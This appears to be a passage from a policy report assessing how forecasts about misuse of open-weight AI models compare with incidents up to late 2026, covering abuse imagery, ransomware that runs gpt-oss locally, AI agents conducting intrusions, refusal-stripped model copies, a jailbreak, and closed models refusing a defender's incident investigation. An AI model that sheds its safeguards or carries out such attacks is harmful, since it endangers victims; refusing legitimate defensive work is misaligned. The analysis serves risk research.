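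The evidence of little misuse is limited because OpenAI was watching public forums. Solaiman and colleagues could not rule out misuse by governments or sophisticated criminals, and they knew that several governments had experimented with the model. OpenAI released the largest version, which had worried it most, at the same time as the final report, so nobody had yet observed how people used it. The delay may also have prevented some misuse, making the warning look less justified than it was. But Solaiman and colleagues thought media coverage of the announcement had prompted much of the discussion among would-be abusers.

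Keeping the largest version of GPT-2 private permanently would probably have achieved little, because students at two universities had already reproduced the model. A student in Munich decided against publishing after talking to researchers, but a group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done.

OpenAI was right about the kind of harm but expected it much too early. By 2025, six years after OpenAI described the harm, Wallace and colleagues could cite reports of attackers using language models to write phishing messages. However, OpenAI had found such misuse among users of its own closed models.

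### Open image models

Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion in August 2022 without forecasting how much abuse would follow. The licence forbade using the model to exploit minors, the model card listed impersonating people without their consent as misuse, and the accompanying software included an explicit-image filter that users could switch off.

Much of the abuse that followed involved modified open models, and most of it was of the kinds those documents had named. Within about a year, the Internet Watch Foundation had counted thousands of AI-generated abuse images. Stability AI published no estimate, so nobody can say whether it misjudged the model's ability or the number of people who would abuse it. The company clearly foresaw the kind of harm, and to prevent it relied on a licence that offenders ignored and a filter they could remove.

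Some of this would have happened anyway. People were making fake nudes with photo editors and face-swapping programs before 2022, and the reports about Grok suggest that a closed model can also produce criminal images when its safeguards fail. But a closed provider can repair its filter for every user at once, and closed services rarely let users train a model on a particular victim. Offenders would therefore probably have produced much less without open weights, although nobody has measured the difference.

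This harm arrived much faster than GPT-2's, probably because generating the image is most of the crime. The person who does it needs no further skill, materials or accomplice. By contrast, a phishing email does harm only if somebody falls for it, and a person with instructions for growing a pathogen still has to make them work in a laboratory.

### gpt-oss after 16 months

Özcan and colleagues report that people made hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed. This does not count against OpenAI's conclusions, because its study assumed that attackers would remove them.

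In cybersecurity, OpenAI's study compared gpt-oss only with o3, a closed model, so it could not show whether gpt-oss gave hackers something better than they could already download. CAISI's later Cybench tests are more informative. They put gpt-oss ahead of all three DeepSeek models, which suggests that it may have been one of the best open-weight models for hacking for a few months. It could still have been far below the High threshold, because the DeepSeek models were also weak by the standards of late 2026.

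In biology, the dispute is over how to interpret OpenAI's own scores. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that the best models on the tacit-knowledge test, open and closed, scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. If several models are that close to experts, showing that a new one is no better is weak evidence that any of them is safe.

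Özcan and colleagues make a related complaint, that OpenAI judged gpt-oss against a moving target. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, without comparable evaluations. For gpt-oss itself this is reassuring. An attacker who had been denied it would have had to wait only a few weeks for a substitute, so the release can have added little. Over many releases, though, small additions compound, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns. If ten in a row each raise attackers' success rate by a modest 5%, the total increase is

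1.05¹⁰ − 1 ≈ 63%.

The closest thing to an incident came within weeks of the release, and involved a program that a New York University team later told the security company ESET was its research prototype. ESET had announced the program as the first AI-powered ransomware and named it PromptLock. Security Boulevard's *NYU Scientists Develop, ESET Detects First AI-Powered Ransomware* (2025) reports that PromptLock ran a freely available OpenAI model, the smaller gpt-oss-20b, locally to write malicious scripts as it went along. It could steal, encrypt or destroy a victim's files without an operator choosing which. Samples had appeared on VirusTotal, a site for checking suspicious files, but ESET had seen no attacks.

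The OECD monitor's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025) sensibly describes PromptLock as a potential threat that had caused no actual harm. But PromptLock shows that malware can use a downloaded model, so no provider can cut it off. It also shows a gap in the pre-release study, which concentrated on gpt-oss-120b because it was the more capable model. A criminal who wants to run a model on an ordinary computer may prefer the smaller one.

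### What a lack of incidents shows

None of the investigations described so far traced a serious attack to gpt-oss. How reassuring this is depends on how often investigators would be able to identify the model's role in such an attack.

Let *λ* be the true number of serious incidents a year, and *d* the probability that investigators both detect an incident and attribute it to the model. In *T* years the public should hear of about *λdT* cases. If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of hearing of none is

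e^(−*λdT*).

This falls to 5% when *λdT* is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the yearly number of incidents is

*λ* ≈ 3 / (*dT*).

The period from 5 August 2025 to early December 2026 is 1.33 years. If *d* = 0.1, finding no incidents in that time rules out a rate above about 23 a year at the usual 95% confidence level. The values of *d* here and in the table are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real value.

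| Chance of detecting and attributing an incident | Upper bound after 16 months with no known case |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.5 a year |
| 50% | 4.5 a year |
| 10% | 23 a year |
| 1% | 225 a year |

A true figure of zero would fit the record just as well as the upper bound, so the bound is not an estimate of how many incidents occurred. The record can distinguish between very different incident rates but not between similar ones. With *d* = 0.1, a rate of 30 incidents a year would leave no recorded incidents only about 2% of the time, so a rate of 30 is unlikely. A rate of five a year would leave none 51% of the time and a rate of one a year 88% of the time, so someone who believed in either of these rates before the release has little reason to switch to the other.

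The calculation also favors the model, because an attack in November 2026 could hardly have been investigated and traced by early December. If investigators typically need six months, only the first ten months count, and the bound at *d* = 0.1 rises from 23 to 36.

For very large disasters, *d* should be close to 1, which lowers the bound to about 2.3 a year. That is still too high to be reassuring, because even one catastrophe every ten years would be alarming. Ruling out that rate at the same standard would take 30 years without a catastrophe, even with perfect detection.

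### DeepSeek and its successors

The early DeepSeek models came with no published forecast about modified copies, so any harm has to be compared with warnings from others. The most useful is *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published by the UK's NCSC in May 2025, as reported in ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*. The NCSC thought it highly likely that AI would increase the number and impact of intrusions by improving existing techniques rather than creating new kinds of attack. It expected only highly capable states to make full use of AI in advanced operations, and most other groups to use or adapt commercial and open-source models.

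So far this assessment looks right. In November 2026 the UK cyber centre reported a marked rise in AI-driven attacks. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers broke into organisations and disrupted their work by guessing weak passwords and abusing badly protected connections between programs, the sort of problems that organisations accumulate over years and don't fix. They didn't use new vulnerabilities, or even known ones that the victims had failed to patch.

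A forecast of more cyberattacks would probably come true in any year, so the rise is only weak confirmation. The prediction that these would be old attacks done faster was more likely to be wrong, and the November notice supports that part best. However, the NCSC is judging its own forecast, and the forecast period does not end for another year. The forecast also covered AI in general, not just open-weight models, and some of the attacks on which the November notice is based may have used closed models.

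The rise began in September 2026, just after Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3, then the strongest open-weight model for hacking. The timing suggests a link but does not establish one. Free attack frameworks such as Artex and Cairn, which attackers can connect to closed models, also appeared during the year and could also explain the rise. The NCSC has published nothing that separates the two explanations. Guessing passwords does not require GLM-5.3, since a much weaker model would be enough if it were cheap enough to run all day.

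Tests of capability have been least helpful here. The Chinese hackers in NDTV's report relied on DeepSeek rather than Kimi K3, which is more powerful but costlier. An assessor who ranked the models by their hacking scores would have worried about the wrong one, at least in 2026. In the earlier formula, price and convenience seem to have affected *N* more than the best models affected *p*.

MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* reports AISI's more specific warning, that open models could soon match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos and a cyber version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By September, GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview at writing exploits. The warning about capability was borne out quickly, but no public investigation has tied GLM-5.3 to an attack. Its weights had been available for only about 14 weeks by early December, so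 with *d* = 0.1 the upper bound is still around 110 attacks a year.

In the attacks that investigators have reconstructed, AI often played a smaller part than the headlines suggest. In Unit 42's case, the agent running on DeepSeek never broke in. Unit 42 argues that it failed only narrowly, because the targets happened to have the right settings. That is fair, since targets with a less careful administrator would have been vulnerable. Unit 42's claim that the agent did hundreds of hours of manual targeting work in minutes is harder to accept, since a competent person with a few scripts could surely have done it in a day or two.

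Secondary reports also change some details. Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) says the operator attacked more than 460 systems by hand, but Unit 42's report gives that figure for manual and autonomous attempts combined.

A case in Thailand went further. The Record reports that hackers spying on the finance ministry had reached several of its systems, and that Hermes, the same open-source agent, appeared to have run much of the operation. The security company Hunt.io found the hackers' files on a server they had left open while the intrusion was under way, but had not established how they first got in. Hermes can work with different models, so the attackers may not have used an open-weight one.

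### Biology

Özcan and colleagues cite an earlier warning from the International AI Safety Report that future open-weight releases would probably help even moderately skilled people with cyberattacks or biological experiments. Considerable evidence supports the part of this warning about models' biological abilities. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models first reached AISI's expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024 and now exceed it by up to 60%. In late 2024, AISI saw the first models to write experimental protocols that experts judged accurate, and researchers have since shown that such protocols are feasible in a laboratory.

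Those findings describe the most advanced models AISI tested, which have generally been closed. Open-weight models have usually followed within months, so they will probably reach similar capabilities. But a model that answers questions better than an expert does not necessarily enable a novice to produce a pathogen, because the novice still needs materials, equipment and the ability to recognise when something has gone wrong.

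The public record contains suspicious use of Claude and Mindgard's jailbreak of Kimi, but no confirmed biological attack involving a downloaded model. No test described here has given an altered gpt-oss to novices in a laboratory, which is the situation OpenAI's threshold concerns. In 16 months, no one has seriously tried to refute the prediction that the model would give them no meaningful help.

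### Two readings of the record

Some people conclude that the harm has been smaller than feared. Their best argument starts with GPT-2, whose developer warned of serious misuse and then found almost none. Many far stronger models have appeared in the seven years since, and no known catastrophe has come from open weights. The AI attacks that defenders see mostly exploit weaknesses that ordinary care could have fixed. According to ITPro, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, blames the threatened surge in incidents on vulnerabilities that organisations have tolerated for too long, not on new kinds of attack created by AI.

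Open-weight models have also helped defenders. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines after closed models' safeguards blocked its investigation of the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. Running the model locally also kept stolen credentials and other sensitive data in-house. With AI, the company finished in hours an analysis that would normally take days. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, says the company reconstructed more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. Incident databases don't record damage that a model helped to prevent, so counting only harm makes openness look worse than it is.

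The Hugging Face case is good evidence because the attack was real, the closed models refused to help, and the downloaded model did the job. It has some limits, though. A closed model would presumably have been just as fast if its provider had let the company use it, so the advantage of open weights was access and privacy more than speed. Providers could offer approved defenders models with fewer restrictions, though an organisation under attack may not have time to apply. Hugging Face also has an obvious interest in open models.

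Others think the same record undercounts harm, and that harm follows capability after a delay. They can point out that Unit 42 and Hunt.io both learned what they did because attackers accidentally exposed their own files. Attackers who run a model privately and secure their servers would appear in neither report. According to NDTV, the seller of hacking software that consulted ChatGPT was a firm of about ten people with at least four hacking groups as customers. ChatGPT is closed, but if such a firm used a downloaded model, the model's help could reach several campaigns, and the victims would have no way of knowing.

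The delay is plausible too. Language models became useful for phishing years after GPT-2, and attack frameworks that make models practical to use in attacks seem to have spread only in 2026. On this view, the safe record of gpt-oss since its release is weak evidence that GLM-5.3 will be safe, because the newer model can do things the older one could not.

Open image models are the clearest evidence against the general claim that fears about open weights have outrun the harm. They have hurt large numbers of people, mostly women and children, and the harm is continuing. It is easy to overlook because the public argument about open weights is so often about bioweapons and hacking.

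GPT-2 is a difficult case for people who expect harm to come after a delay. If a harm can arrive six years later through different, mostly closed models, then almost any failed warning can be excused as early. People who expect a delay should say how long it will be and what they expect to see at the end of it, because otherwise no year without the harm can count as evidence against their view. For instance, they could predict that by the end of 2027 police will have found downloaded models on the computers of a specified share of arrested hackers.

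The evidence on cybersecurity doesn't fully support either side. Attacks using AI have clearly increased and caused real damage, so the fear has some basis. But it is unknown how much of the damage depended on open weights, and the best-documented cases don't help much, since the operator Unit 42 reported on used DeepSeek's own service. Cheap open models very probably account for some of the rise. Nobody outside the agencies can say whether they account for a tenth of it or most of it, and the agencies may not know either.

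Both sides of the debate over biological harm have almost no evidence. The absence of a recorded disaster does not show that the fear was exaggerated, because a rare disaster would probably not have happened yet even if the fear was justified. A large outbreak would also be hard to hide, so the absence of one on record is not evidence of hidden harm.

The table gives a judgment on each prediction as of early December 2026. "Confidence" means confidence in the outcome given in the second column.

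| Prediction or warning | Outcome so far | Confidence | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 could cheapen fake news, impersonation and online abuse (2019) | Able to write convincing text; almost no misuse observed in the first nine months | Moderate | OpenAI could not see skilled groups, and the largest version had only just come out |
| Stable Diffusion: no forecast, but its terms named exploiting minors and impersonation as misuse (2022) | Widespread abuse of those kinds, much of it with modified open models | High | Nobody has measured how much would have happened with other tools |
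| gpt-oss stays below High in biology even after malicious retraining (2025) | Not refuted, but barely tested | Low | No trial with novices, and no repeat of the retraining with newer methods |
| gpt-oss stays below High in cybersecurity even after malicious retraining (2025) | Not refuted; no serious attack traced to it | Moderate | Better software around the model may have raised its ability |
| gpt-oss adds little to the biological risk from other open-weight models (2025) | Probably right, since similar models followed within weeks | Moderate | Small additions can accumulate over many releases |
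| AI will bring more intrusions by existing methods, not new kinds of attack (NCSC, 2025) | Right so far | Moderate to high | The NCSC is judging its own forecast, and the role of open weights is unclear |
| Open models could soon match leading closed models at hacking (AISI, 2026) | Nearly true of writing exploits within months; no attack publicly traced to GLM-5.3 | High for ability, low for use | Its weights had been public for only about 14 weeks |
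| Open weights will help moderately skilled people with dangerous biology (International AI Safety Report) | Models' knowledge has advanced; no confirmed attack | Low | A rare disaster could be likely over decades and still not have happened yet |
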